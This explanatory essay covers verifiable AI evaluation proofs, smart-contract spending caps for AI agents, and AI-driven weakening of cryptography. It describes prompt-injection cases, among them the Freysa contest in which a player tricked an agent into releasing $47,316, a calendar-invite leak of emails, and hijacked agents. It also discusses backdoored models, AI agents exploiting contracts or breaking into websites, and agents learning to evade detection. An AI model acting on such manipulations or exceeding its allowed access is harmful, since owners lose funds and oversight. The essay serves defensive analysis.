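The proofs are still useful for verifying test scores. Developers keep their weights secret for commercial reasons, so outsiders usually cannot check the scores they publish. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated a way to do so. The developer commits to the weights, runs the test and proves that each answer came from them. It can publish all the answers with their proofs, or combine them into a further proof that reveals only the score. Customers can then check their own replies against the same commitment. The largest language model in the demonstration had only 250,000 parameters, but proofs now work for models of commercial size.

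An auditor should choose the test questions after the developer commits to the model's weights, because a developer that sees the questions earlier can train the model on them. South and colleagues suggest that a regulator could also keep a test set private and publish only its hash. They acknowledge that a proven result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) introduced ZkAudit, which extends this to the training data. The developer commits to the data and the weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor can then send any program that takes the data and weights as input, and the developer returns the program's output with a proof. The data and weights stay with the developer, but the model's architecture becomes public.

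In one trial, the auditor's program checked whether any of 1,020 flower photographs in a training set resembled a copyright holder's picture. The audit cost $108. Another program checked whether a film recommendation system was ranking a film lower than its own model implied. That audit cost 42 cents for an answer accurate to within 5 percentage points and $10.59 for one accurate to within 1. Both models were small, and proving the full training of a large language model is still far too expensive. The flower audit also covered only the last stage of training, because the model started from a public one that others had trained on different pictures. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues state that ZkAudit doesn't protect against poisoned data.

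To prove something about a model's behavior, an auditor must be able to write the question as a program, which is possible for some kinds of fairness. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes Confidential-PROFITT, which proves that a decision tree met a fairness constraint during training while keeping the tree and the data secret. The proof covers only that constraint, and people may reasonably disagree about whether the constraint captures what they mean by fair.

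A provider could use the same kind of proof to show that a safety filter had run. Many companies use a second model to screen replies for dangerous content. This filter gives each reply a score, so the provider can commit to the filter and prove that a particular reply scored below the limit. This would catch a provider that switched the filter off to save money, but not a dangerous reply that the filter had wrongly scored as safe.

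Zero-knowledge proofs are probably the wrong tool for a filter that handles every reply. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) compares the options and recommends these proofs for on-demand audits, and sampling or trusted hardware for large volumes. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes safety tests that run inside a trusted execution environment. The environment's attestation shows which model took which test, so outsiders have to trust the chip but not the auditor's staff or computers.

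### Models that prove their answers

For some tasks, a user can check the answer itself, regardless of which model produced it. Shafi Goldwasser, who worked on the backdoor result, also helped develop this approach. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) imagine a student who gets the answer 42 from a model that scores 90% on algebra tests. The score is an average, so the student can't tell from it whether this answer is among the wrong 10%.

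They propose training the model to prove its answers correct to a verifier, a short program that people have written for the task and proved reliable. The verifier may send the model queries over several rounds before it accepts or rejects an answer. It must be sound, meaning that for any input and any behavior by the model, it accepts a wrong answer with at most some tiny probability s. If the verifier accepts a share β of the model's answers, at least a share β − s of all the answers are correct. Unlike a test score, the verifier's decisions also show the user which answers to rely on.

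Amit and colleagues trained a small model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove that its answer was right. For 1,071 and 462, the answer is 21. The model can prove this by also giving the equation 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21. The verifier checks the equation and confirms that 21 divides both numbers. Because of the equation, any number that divides both must also divide 21, so no common divisor can be larger. If the model had answered 7, it could not have given a similar equation that comes to 7, because 462 and 1,071 are both multiples of 21.

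Soundness holds for every model, including one that has been poisoned or backdoored. Such a model may give no answer or fail to prove a correct one, but the verifier will almost never accept a wrong answer from it. For tasks with a verifier, this removes the danger of wrong answers from hidden behaviour, which testing could not do. It also makes a proof of inference unnecessary, unless the customer has paid for a particular model.

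Mathematical proofs in languages such as Lean work this way, and so does software with a formal specification. So do timetables, because a program can easily confirm that no teacher has two classes at once. The payment agent's rules on suppliers and amounts also qualify. In principle, the approach could extend much further, because interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though producing them may take an impractical amount of time.

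Defining a correct answer is harder. No one can write a short program that decides whether an invoice is genuine or whether medical advice is wise. A person could act as the verifier, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that classical guarantees assume a verifier that carries out every check exactly, while human reviewers make mistakes. A specification can also leave out something important. If it covers only the order of a customer list, a program can provably sort the list correctly and still send a copy to a stranger.

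### Safety claims that become easier to check

In October 2026 METR published a review of what Anthropic had reported about the risk of serious harm from misaligned models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they relied solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing.

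Proofs could let readers check several facts in a report of this kind without relying on the company's word. They could show that the test results came from the model that customers use, that the company calculated the scores correctly, and that a named filter examined a stated sample of replies. If the company had committed to its list of tests in advance, reviewers could also see whether it had left out any bad results. These are all claims about what the company did, so the company knows whether they are true, but an outsider may doubt them.

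Even the developer doesn't know whether its model would behave well in a situation that nobody has tested. A proof that the developer ran its tests faithfully would not help answer that question. Better tests might help, and so would research that lets people read a model's aims from its weights. The developer could then use proofs to show outsiders the results without revealing the weights.

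## Whether smart contracts can limit what an AI agent does

A firm can limit what an AI agent can do even if it can't predict how the agent will behave. If the agent's money sits in a smart contract that pays out at most $500 a day, the firm can work out roughly how much it might lose without knowing whether the agent will work as intended, make mistakes or follow a thief's instructions.

### A wallet with rules

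Anyone with the secret key to an ordinary cryptocurrency wallet can spend everything in it. LambdaClass' *Ethereum Agent*, which presents the company's own tool for agents, points out that the usual programming libraries for Ethereum have no spending limits and no step at which a human approves a payment, because programmers wrote them for people who look at each transaction before signing it.

A firm can instead keep the money in a smart contract and give the agent a key that the contract accepts only for certain payments. Suppose the firm puts $20,000 in such a contract so that its agent can buy credit reports and other data. To pay a seller, the agent signs a request containing the seller's address and the amount. The contract checks that the agent's key is still valid and that the seller is on the firm's approved list. It then adds the amount to whatever the agent has spent in the past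 24 hours, and pays only if the total is no more than $500. If the agent has already spent $430, it can pay at most $70 more at that point, even if it splits a larger payment in two.

The firm keeps a separate key for changing the rules and cancelling the agent's key. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) lists other rules an agent's wallet should support, including time limits, restrictions on which assets the agent may use, and human approval above a certain amount. The contract can also hold a large payment for a day, so someone at the firm has time to cancel it.

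Suppose a malicious web page takes control of the agent at noon on Monday, and the firm notices and cancels the key at noon on Thursday. The most the firm can lose is

$500 per day × 3 days = $1,500

This limit holds whatever the model does, even if a thief has copied the agent's key. The possible loss depends on how the contract counts days and how soon somebody notices the theft. If the count resets at midnight, a three-day period that starts at noon covers four dates, so the loss could reach $2,000. A thief who went undetected for 30 days could take $15,000. A key that expired after a week would keep the loss to $3,500 even if nobody was watching. The approved list should reduce the loss further, because the thief would need an accomplice among the approved sellers.

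Human approval is not always a dependable safeguard. ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* reports that in September 2025 Eito Miyamura, the founder of EdisonWatch, showed that an attacker could use a calendar invitation to make ChatGPT leak a user's private emails. ChatGPT asked for confirmation first, but Miyamura warned that people tire of such decisions and press "confirm" without thinking.

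In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (Buterin, 2026), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin thinks it reasonable to let an agent spend $100 a day without asking. Riskier actions would need approval from both a person and a language model, and the person could overrule the model only after a delay or extra effort. He hopes that people and models make different mistakes. If each wrongly approved 5% of fraudulent payments, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would approve only 0.25%. But their mistakes may well overlap, because a forged invoice good enough to fool one could also fool the other.

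A bank can also put a daily limit on a card, and it may be able to recover money lost to fraud. A smart contract suits a firm whose agent has to pay sellers that don't take cards, or a firm that doesn't want to rely on a payment company to apply the limit. Gong broadly favours blockchain payments for agents but doesn't think every financial agent should use them.

### What can break the $1,500 limit

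The calculation assumes that the contract is correct, that the agent has no other way to reach the firm's money, and that the only harm that matters is the loss of assets on the blockchain.

If the contract has a flaw, a thief may be able to take the whole $20,000. The DAO lost its investors' ether this way in 2016. In November 2025, someone stole more than $120 million from Balancer, a cryptocurrency trading application, by exploiting an error in how it rounded numbers, according to Xiao, Killian and colleagues.

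If the firm stores its own key on the server where the agent runs, the agent may find it and raise the cap. Some contracts are upgradeable, meaning that someone holds a key that can replace the code, and anyone who gets that key can remove the cap. An agent that knows the company's credit card number can spend money without using the contract. Caps on separate wallets also add up. If the firm runs ten agents, each with its own wallet, and all ten read the same malicious page, it could lose $5,000 a day.

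Other kinds of harm don't involve the wallet. An agent can email the firm's customer list to a stranger without spending anything, and the OpenAI agents that broke into other organisations' websites in 2026 didn't need a payment to do it. An agent could also leak its owner's personal details through permitted payments, so Buterin recommends limiting the number and size of an agent's transactions and the data attached to them.

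Gong concludes that smart contracts alone are not enough, because a contract can't check whether a web page manipulated the agent or whether the data the agent bought was worth anything. Gong would put simple rules in the wallet, where they hold even if the rest of the system misbehaves, and leave judgements to software and people outside it. A small payment to an approved data seller could go through automatically, while a new seller, an unusual amount or a change to the wallet's permissions would go to a person. Gong would also send some decisions for review when the agent seems surprisingly confident, since an attacker may have caused that confidence.

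### Deposits that an agent can lose

A cap limits the damage from misconduct but doesn't discourage it. Some blockchain designers therefore want agents to put down a deposit, or stake, which a smart contract confiscates if they misbehave. Ethereum already does this to depositors who sign conflicting blocks.

Suppose the operator of an agent that sells credit reports deposits $10,000. The operator could gain an amount G by cheating, and the chance of detection is p. If the operator keeps the gain but loses the stake S when caught, cheating is unprofitable on average only if

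G < p · S

With a 5% chance of detection, the right-hand side is 0.05 × $10,000, or $500. If the operator must also give back the gain when caught, the threshold rises to $526. A stake of $10,000 therefore deters only small frauds. To deter a $50,000 fraud at the same rate of detection, the operator would have to deposit $1 million. Better detection alone wouldn't be enough, because even an operator who was certain to be caught would give up $10,000 to keep $50,000.

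A spending cap helps deter theft by reducing the possible gain. If a wallet contract limits theft to $1,500, the same $10,000 stake is enough to deter it when the chance of detection is above 15%.

Misconduct is easiest to detect when it leaves evidence that a contract can check. Two conflicting blocks signed by the same depositor are enough to show that the depositor broke the rules. A careless credit report leaves no such proof, so a person or another AI system has to judge it and report the verdict, which brings back the oracle problem. The judge will also make mistakes. If it wrongly confiscated the stake after one honest job in a thousand, the average cost would be $10 per job, far too much for an agent that sells reports at 50 cents each.

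Deterrence also requires someone who minds losing the money. A human operator does, so a stake gives the operator a reason to choose a careful model and supervise it. The model has no obvious use for money. It might avoid the penalty if its developers trained it to maximise profit after penalties, but the same training could teach it to avoid detection instead of misconduct. A stake can't influence an agent that doesn't know about it, or one that an attacker has tricked into believing it is following the rules. No published experiment seems to have tested whether AI agents behave better when they have a deposit to lose.

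### The Freysa contest

A contest in November 2024 showed that a warning may do little to stop an AI agent that misunderstands what it is doing. The agent, Freysa, controlled a pool of cryptocurrency, and its creators invited the public to persuade it to hand over the money. Its instructions included the warning "If you decide to send the money, then you will fail" and a statement that nothing could change this rule.

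Players paid for each message. The first cost $10, and the price rose 0.78% with every message after that, so the 482nd would have cost about $420. The prize pool received 70% of the fees. According to Bitcoinist, the game started at 9 p.m. on 22 November. Over the following days, players appealed to Freysa's higher purpose, and at least one posed as a security auditor.

The 482nd attempt succeeded, according to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024). A player called p0pular.eth convinced Freysa that the function for releasing the prize also accepted incoming money, then offered to donate $100. Freysa called the function to accept the donation, which sent the player the whole pool, worth $47,316. A total of 195 people took part.

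The payment software worked correctly by paying when Freysa approved a transfer. Its designers had left the only important decision, whether to approve one, to the language model. Freysa had refused 481 times, but one mistake was enough to lose all the money. A cap of $500 a day would have limited the winner's payout to $500 and given the owners time to correct the agent's misunderstanding. A contract with no way to release the money could have enforced the original instruction perfectly, but it would have made the contest impossible.

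Freysa was a game played with a 2024 model, and newer models may resist the same trick. The game is still a useful example because its players had a financial reason to keep trying, as thieves would.

### Buterin's four roles for AI

Ten months before Freysa, Buterin published an essay on how blockchains and AI might work together. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin details four ways cryptocurrency and AI can overlap* (2024) lists his four categories, which are based on the AI system's role.

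An AI system can be a player, taking part in a market or contest whose rules stay mostly the same. Trading programs have done this for years, and Buterin thought it the most promising use. It can be an interface, for example by explaining to a wallet's owner what a transaction will do or warning of a likely scam. Buterin saw great potential in this but also risks, because users may rely on a warning system that scammers have learned to evade. It can act as the rules, as when a contract uses a language model to settle a dispute and pays the winning side. Finally, and hardest to get right in Buterin's view, it can be the objective, where people use a blockchain to build and run an AI system that other applications can trust.

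His main warning about AI as the rules is that secret and public models both carry risks. Users can't check how a secret model decides, so they have to trust whoever runs it, while an attacker can download a public model and practise offline. Freysa's players had to practise on the real agent, where each attempt cost money and the owners could see it. Someone with a copy of the model can privately try a million messages and then send the contract the one that works. Proofs of inference would help the attacker in one respect, because they guarantee that the contract will use exactly the model the attacker practised on.

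A provider could keep the weights secret and use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the committed model gave the verdict. But attackers can still learn a lot about a hidden model by querying it many times, so the contract would also have to limit how often people can query it.

Buterin returned to this warning in September 2025, when he called naive "AI governance" a bad idea. He wrote that if an AI system decides who gets funding, people will put instructions to send them all the money anywhere the system might read. He preferred what he calls info finance, an open market in which anyone can enter a model and a human jury evaluates the results. This would give outsiders an incentive to find and quickly report faulty models.

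In a reply collected by ForkLog, one user argued that governance by AI could work well if smart contracts specified and limited what the AI may do. Such contracts could limit the size of a loss. For example, a contract could ensure that a fund pays out no more than $100,000 a month, and only to registered projects, but a dishonest project could still trick the model into giving it the whole amount. In another reply, Sreeram Kannan, who founded the blockchain company EigenLayer, thought that developers would soon stop people from talking models out of their instructions. He doubted that info finance suits public goods, because there may never be an objective way to decide which project most deserves money.

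Buterin's more recent proposals give AI a smaller role and put checks on it. According to ForkLog, he defined security in February 2026 as minimising the difference between what a user wants and what the system does. A user would state an intention, see a simulation of its effects, and then press "OK" or "Cancel". The personal set-up he described in April keeps his agent in a sandbox and lets it send messages to other people only with his confirmation.

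He hasn't entirely given up on using AI as the rules. The April post also describes a way to pay for online services anonymously, in which users who send abusive requests can lose a deposit. An AI model that both sides had agreed on could judge which requests were abusive, and a smart contract could enforce the verdict. An attacker could practise on that model too, but would have much less to gain than from one that controlled a large fund.

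### AI that finds flaws in contracts

AI agents may also attack the contracts that are supposed to limit them. Smart contracts are attractive targets because their code is often public and they hold money that a thief can take at once. These features also make attacks easy to measure, since researchers can copy a blockchain as it stood on a certain date and see how much an agent steals from the copy.

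Xiao and colleagues, who worked in research programmes run by Anthropic and MATS, released a test of this kind called SCONE-bench in December 2025. It contains 405 contracts that thieves robbed between 2020 and 2025. An agent has an hour to find the flaw and write a program that exploits it, and it succeeds if it gains at least 0.1 ether, or 0.1 of the equivalent currency. Ten models, with eight attempts each, together broke into 207 of the contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated money.

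The training data for some of these models may have included accounts of the thefts. Three models together successfully attacked 19 of 34 contracts that had been robbed too recently to appear in that data, taking $4.6 million. The amount taken by the best models had doubled every 1.3 months over the previous year. However, two contracts accounted for 92% of the $4.6 million, so the dollar totals depend as much on which contracts happened to hold a lot of money as on the models' skill.

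The researchers also looked for flaws that nobody had reported. They ran two models on copies of 2,849 recently created contracts, and each model found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running one of the models, GPT-5, cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. The average profit was only $109 per flaw, but it showed that an automated search could pay for itself. Xiao and colleagues expected the cost to fall as models improved and attackers learned which contracts to skip.

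OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security company OtterSec released EVMbench in February 2026, using 120 flaws that human auditors had found. The best agents detected 45.6% of them and exploited 72.2% of a selected subset. Peng, Wu and Zhou suspected that some models had seen the audit reports, so for *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) they collected 22 thefts that happened after the release of every model they tested.

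*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) updated SCONE-bench with 12 thefts reported in 2026 and tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release because of its hacking ability. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) is a larger test based on 541 real thefts, 200 of which are used to measure attacks.

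| Test | Thefts the agents had to repeat | Success | Simulated takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, December 2025 | 34, too recent for the models' training data | 19, by three models together | $4.6 million |
| Peng and colleagues, March 2026 | 22, from after mid-February 2026 | None | None |
| Cheng and colleagues, May 2026 | 12, reported in 2026 | All 12, by Mythos Preview | $35 million |
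| Huang and colleagues, June 2026 | 200, from 2020 to 2026 | On average 43.7% of the real thief's profit, by GPT-5.5 | $57.4 million |

In the March test, the best agent detected 65% of the flaws, but no agent turned one into a working theft in 110 attempts. In May, Mythos Preview was the only model to succeed with all 12 contracts, and the runner-up took about $20 million. Better models may explain part of the change, but the set-up probably mattered too. Peng and colleagues made agents gather information about the blockchain and obtain the tokens they needed, whereas the original SCONE-bench supplied a million ether or the equivalent at the start. Cheng and colleagues also counted the best of eight attempts.

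The June figures also overstate the return a real attacker could expect from the agents. Huang and colleagues told GPT-5.5 which function contained the flaw and what kind of flaw it was. Its cost of $2.39 per case, or about $480 for all 200, therefore leaves out the search, which a real attacker would also have to pay for. Many of the thefts were also old enough that accounts of them could have been in the model's training data.

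Even so, a firm shouldn't count on obscurity to hide a flaw in its wallet contract. An attacker can afford to examine thousands of obscure contracts at a dollar or two each. Developers have released stronger models since June, so the tests probably understate what agents can do now.

### Audits and proofs by the same models

Contract owners can use these models too, before they put any money at risk and at a lower cost than attackers. In the scan by Xiao and colleagues, an attacker would have spent $1,738 for each flaw found, because the search found nothing in nearly all the contracts. An owner has only one contract to check and could run the same search a hundred times for $122.

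If such a search finds no flaws, that isn't very reassuring yet. Peng and colleagues found that the best of 26 combinations of models and software detected 47.5% of the flaws in EVMbench, and nobody counted false alarms. They recommend that agents look for common errors first and leave the unusual ones to human auditors. Two of the three researchers have ties to BlockSec, a security company, so this conclusion suits their business. But EVMbench's own results support it. When people gave an agent hints about the flaws, its success rate at exploiting them rose from 65.2% to 95.7%.

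Repairing a contract is harder than attacking it. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, a repair passed if it stopped the original theft and still let legitimate transactions through. GPT-5.5 managed this in only 23.4% of cases. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked 98.9% of the thefts, but only 1.1% of its repairs passed because nearly all of them also blocked legitimate users. The researchers could test repairs on just 94 of the 541 contracts, because most of the others had no mechanism for changing their code. Owners can repair an upgradeable contract, but they have to protect the key that can change its rules.

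Some contracts have no active defender. Xiao and colleagues tried to warn the developers of the two contracts in which the agents had found new flaws. One didn't reply, and the other had left no contact details. A well-meaning hacker rescued the money in the first contract. Four days after the agents found the flaw in the second contract, a thief found it too and took about $1,000.

Buterin responds to those who think AI will make secure code impossible by pointing to formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. He wrote in May 2026 that AI could make such proofs much easier to produce. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future* describes the architecture he envisions, in which a small, verified core handles the critical functions and less important code runs in sandboxes around it.

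A wallet contract is a good candidate for the core because its job can be specified briefly and precisely. The specification could state that payments signed with the agent's key never add up to more than $500 in any 24-hour period. A proof covers every possible sequence of payments, including those a more capable model might discover later, whereas a test covers only some. The agent can then remain outside the core, so nobody has to prove anything about its behaviour.

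The proof still depends on the underlying software. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of a file-compression program verified in Lean. The tester fed it unusual inputs and found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that the proof assumed was correct. A wallet contract similarly relies on the compiler that translates its code and on the software that Ethereum's nodes use to run it.

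The specification can also overlook a way of moving money. Many digital currencies let a wallet's owner authorise another contract to withdraw money later. If the firm's specification counts only the payments the agent sends, the agent could stay under $500 a day and still authorise a stranger's contract to withdraw the entire $20,000.

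## Whether the guarantees survive AI that weakens cryptography

The proof that a wallet contract pays out at most $500 a day assumes that only the firm can sign with its secret key. Anyone who could compute that key from the public key could raise the cap with a valid signature. Cryptographers have long considered that calculation infeasible, but in December 2026 the US government disclosed that AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use. It did not name the algorithms.

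### The mathematics behind each part

A blockchain uses several kinds of cryptography, and one can fail while the others hold.

| Part | What it relies on | What an attacker could do if that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Links between blocks, Merkle trees, commitments | Hash functions, such as SHA-256 in Bitcoin | Change an old entry, or commit to two models with one hash |
| Payments from Bitcoin and Ethereum accounts | An elliptic curve called secp256k1 | Sign as the owner and take the money |
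| Votes by Ethereum's depositors | Pairings on a curve called BLS12-381 | Vote in depositors' names and get their deposits confiscated |
| Compact zero-knowledge proofs | Pairings, often on a curve called BN254 | Prove false statements |
| Larger zero-knowledge proofs | Hashes, and in some designs a further conjecture | Prove false statements |

A secret key on secp256k1 is a number k of up to 256 binary digits. The public key is the point on the curve that results from adding together k copies of a fixed starting point, which software can do in about 500 steps by repeatedly doubling the point. The best published method for working back from the public key to k follows routes across the curve until two of them meet, which reveals k. This takes about 2^128 steps, the square root of the roughly 2^256 points on the curve, for the same reason that 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday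 likely.

Cryptographers call this 128-bit security. A machine that took these steps as fast as the whole Bitcoin network computes hashes, about 960 million trillion a second, would need 11 billion years. Each lost bit halves the time. At 102 bits it would need about 170 years, and at 80 bits 21 minutes. A curve can therefore be much weaker than its designers intended and still be safe in practice, until somebody improves the attack.

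A thief who could break secp256k1 still couldn't rewrite old blocks or create coins, but the ledger would record the thefts as valid payments. If SHA-256 failed, the damage would depend on how it failed. A company that could find two inputs with the same hash might use that hash to commit to both a safe model and a dangerous one, then later produce whichever suited it. Someone who could match an existing hash could replace an old entry without redoing any proof of work. Someone who discovered a much faster way to find low hashes could outmine everybody else.

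A pairing is an operation on two curve points that lets a checker confirm a multiplication without seeing the numbers. Pairings make it possible to build proofs of a few hundred bytes, which are small enough for a smart contract to check. *Precompile Summary*, a reference guide to Ethereum's built-in functions, describes the pairing check on the BN254 curve as the fundamental operation for verifying such proofs. Pairings also help attackers, because they translate a problem about the curve into one about ordinary arithmetic, which can be attacked with other methods. Improvements in those methods had already cut BN254's estimated security from 128 bits to about 102, according to Zellic's *BN254 security level*, and the privacy currency Zcash moved to the BLS12-381 curve for that reason.

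Many pairing-based systems start from secret numbers that their founders are supposed to delete. Anyone who fully broke the elliptic curve could recover those numbers and use them to forge proofs. An AI provider could then forge a proof that an expensive model had written a reply that actually came from a cheap one.

Proofs that use only hashes do not depend on elliptic curves. But many of them relied on a conjecture that let them make fewer random checks, and CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed* reported that mathematicians have since refuted it. Designers can repair such a proof by adding checks, which makes it larger and slower. The Ethereum Foundation, which funds much of Ethereum's development, responded in December 2025 by putting security ahead of speed. Brave New Coin's *Ethereum Shifts Focus From Speed to Security With New 2026 Deadline* (2025) describes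 three milestones for the end of 2026, with a final target of 128-bit security. When developers add a second, smaller proof so that a smart contract can check the result, they commonly use pairings, which make the contract depend on elliptic curves again.

### What the government and the companies disclosed

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. A large quantum computer could break elliptic-curve cryptography, but nobody has built one yet. The NSA also gave a newer reason. According to its press release, quoted in cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda's *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), AI companies had told the government of discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently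 in use". *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other agencies added in a joint statement that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses are in "the underlying mathematics", so a software patch won't remove them. They also said the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithm and are keeping their methods and the exact dates secret. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026), the NSA had briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose technical chief, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery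 new and valid.

Some confusion arose because Anthropic had also published a result that week on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The result included no practical attack, but Otto reports that it left the company "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run. The companies say the weaknesses they reported to the government are unrelated to the lattice result.

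### Which algorithms are weak

Valsorda thinks 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people believed. The advisory tells operators to check their systems for certain algorithms, including "elliptic curves other than P-384 or P-521" and pairing-based cryptography. P-384 and P-521 are larger curves, while most pairings use groups of about 256 bits. The list omits RSA, an older method that doesn't use curves, and the advisory accepts both RSA and P-384 as stopgaps. Valsorda also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the news came from AI companies and the agencies reported no progress in building a quantum computer.

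Ryan Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, finds the same list inconclusive. NSA guidance from 2025 already specified P-384 and RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits, so he would expect to see them in the advisory whether or not anyone had found a new attack. He suspects the NSA mainly wanted to hurry buyers and suppliers of equipment that may stay in use for decades.

Hurst's explanation accounts well for the list, which the advisory presents as examples of algorithms that the NSA's existing rules don't approve. It accounts less well for a change Valsorda noticed, which is that the NSA now accepts a widely available combination of ML-KEM with a 256-bit curve, against its own earlier recommendations. The NSA apparently accepts it because it is the quickest protection to install. That suggests urgency, but not which curve is the cause. The wording covers secp256k1 only because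 it is neither P-384 nor P-521, and Valsorda doesn't name it. The list contains no hash functions.

On 6 December the Ethereum Foundation issued a more specific warning. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that the foundation considers a cryptographic system used by privacy applications such as Tornado Cash vulnerable to today's computers, and that it urged Tornado Cash's users to withdraw their money. Tornado Cash pools deposits of equal size. To withdraw to a new address, a user gives a zero-knowledge proof that one of the deposits was theirs, without revealing which one. Someone who could forge this proof could withdraw money they had never deposited.

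Tornado Cash checks these proofs with pairings on BN254, so the warning is probably about that curve. This would support the part of Valsorda's reading about pairings. The Foundation also described the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets as safe, which is some evidence against a practical attack on secp256k1 at present but doesn't establish that secp256k1 still has 128-bit security.

### Bitcoin's and Ethereum's plans

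Bitcoin's price fell by as much as 14% on 3 December, to below $51,000, according to Hedgeweek's *Bitcoin plunges 14% as US security warning raises encryption fears*. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026) reports that James Butterfill, head of research at the investment firm CoinShares, attributed much of the selling to the NSA's warning. The news site CoinDesk also pointed to transfers from very old wallets and talk of higher interest rates, according to Crypto With Block's *Bitcoin Plunges on NSA Quantum Warning* (2026).

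A lower price also weakens proof of work, because miners receive their reward in bitcoin. At $51,000 per bitcoin, a block pays about $160,000, compared with $270,000 in early October. By Budish's formula, which leaves out the cost of buying machines, that payment deters attacks worth up to $3.2 million, down from $5.4 million. Most of this decline came before the warning, but doubts about signatures could make the ledger easier to rewrite by lowering the price, even if SHA-256 is sound.

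On the day of the fall, nine Bitcoin developers made post-quantum signatures their top priority. Their *Joint statement on post-quantum signature prioritization* (Poinsot, Fields and colleagues, 2026) promised draft proposals by the end of January 2027 for a new signature scheme and at least one new type of output to hold coins. The developers knew of no concrete attack and had no private information. *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Gautam Chhugani, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, described bitcoin's price as a bet on whether the upgrade will arrive before quantum computers do. If Valsorda is right, the developers may have less time than that, because an attacker wouldn't need a quantum computer.

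Ethereum has to replace elliptic curves in its accounts, its depositors' votes and its commitments to large batches of data. In November the Ethereum Foundation made this its highest priority and planned to use hash-based methods for all three, according to Basis Desk's *Ethereum Foundation Shifts Priority to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). EconoTimes' *Ethereum Foundation Says Ethereum Is Preparing for Post-Quantum and AI Cryptographic Risks* reports that the research will continue beyond 2027. Buterin had backed hash-based methods in October but left lattices open as a later option, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Backs Ethereum’s Hash-Based Quantum Security Plan*. Anthropic's lattice result has since made his caution about lattices look sensible. The NSA's approved list also includes two hash-based schemes for signing software and firmware (Stern, 2026).

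The computer scientist Leslie Lamport published the simplest hash-based signature in 1979. The signer makes 256 pairs of secret random numbers and publishes the hash of each number. To sign a message, the signer hashes it into 256 binary digits, then reveals one number from each pair, the first if the corresponding digit is 0 and the second if it is 1. Anyone can hash the revealed numbers and compare the results with the published hashes. The scheme's security depends only on the security of the hash function, but a signature contains 256 numbers of 32 bytes each, or 8,192 bytes, whereas a modern Bitcoin signature takes 64. The signer can also use each set of secrets only once.

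Later designs are smaller and use a Merkle tree to join many single-use keys. Post-quantum signatures can still take up to 6 kilobytes, according to Basis Desk's *Vitalik Buterin Endorses leanPCS for Ethereum Quantum Defense* (2026). Ethereum's developers therefore want to replace many signatures with one combined proof.

### Why migration depends on agreement

The US government can order its agencies to change their cryptography. An executive order gives agencies until the end of 2030 to replace key exchange in their most important systems and until the end of 2031 to replace signatures, according to *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (Ars Technica, 2026). A memorandum from the White House budget office, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (OMB, 2026), directs each agency to plan its migration.

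Nobody can give Bitcoin's users such an order. Poinsot and colleagues can write the proposals, but they acknowledge that adoption depends on the users. Miners and other nodes have to install the new software, and wallet makers have to support it. The Taproot upgrade, which introduced a new kind of signature, took from January 2018 to November 2021 even though it met little opposition.

Each owner then has to send their coins to a new address. If 50 million addresses needed one payment each, and a block held 3,000 payments, the move would fill every block for almost four months. It would probably take much longer, because people would still want to make other payments.

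Some owners will never move their coins, because they have died, lost their keys or not heard the news. Many of Bitcoin's earliest outputs, including coins that Nakamoto mined, contain the public key itself, so anyone who broke secp256k1 could take them. Most later addresses contain only a hash of the key, which keeps the key hidden until the owner first spends from the address. A thief would then have about ten minutes to compute the secret key and offer miners a rival payment with a higher fee while the original payment waits for a block.

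Bitcoin's users could leave the exposed coins to whoever breaks the curve first, or they could agree on a date after which nodes reject the old signatures. A deadline would stop thieves but also freeze the coins of living owners who missed it. The Bitcoin engineer Jameson Lopp and several others drafted a proposal for such a deadline in 2025, with years of notice. Either way, some people would lose coins that Bitcoin's rules were meant to let only them spend. The developers' pledge of 3 December doesn't address this choice.

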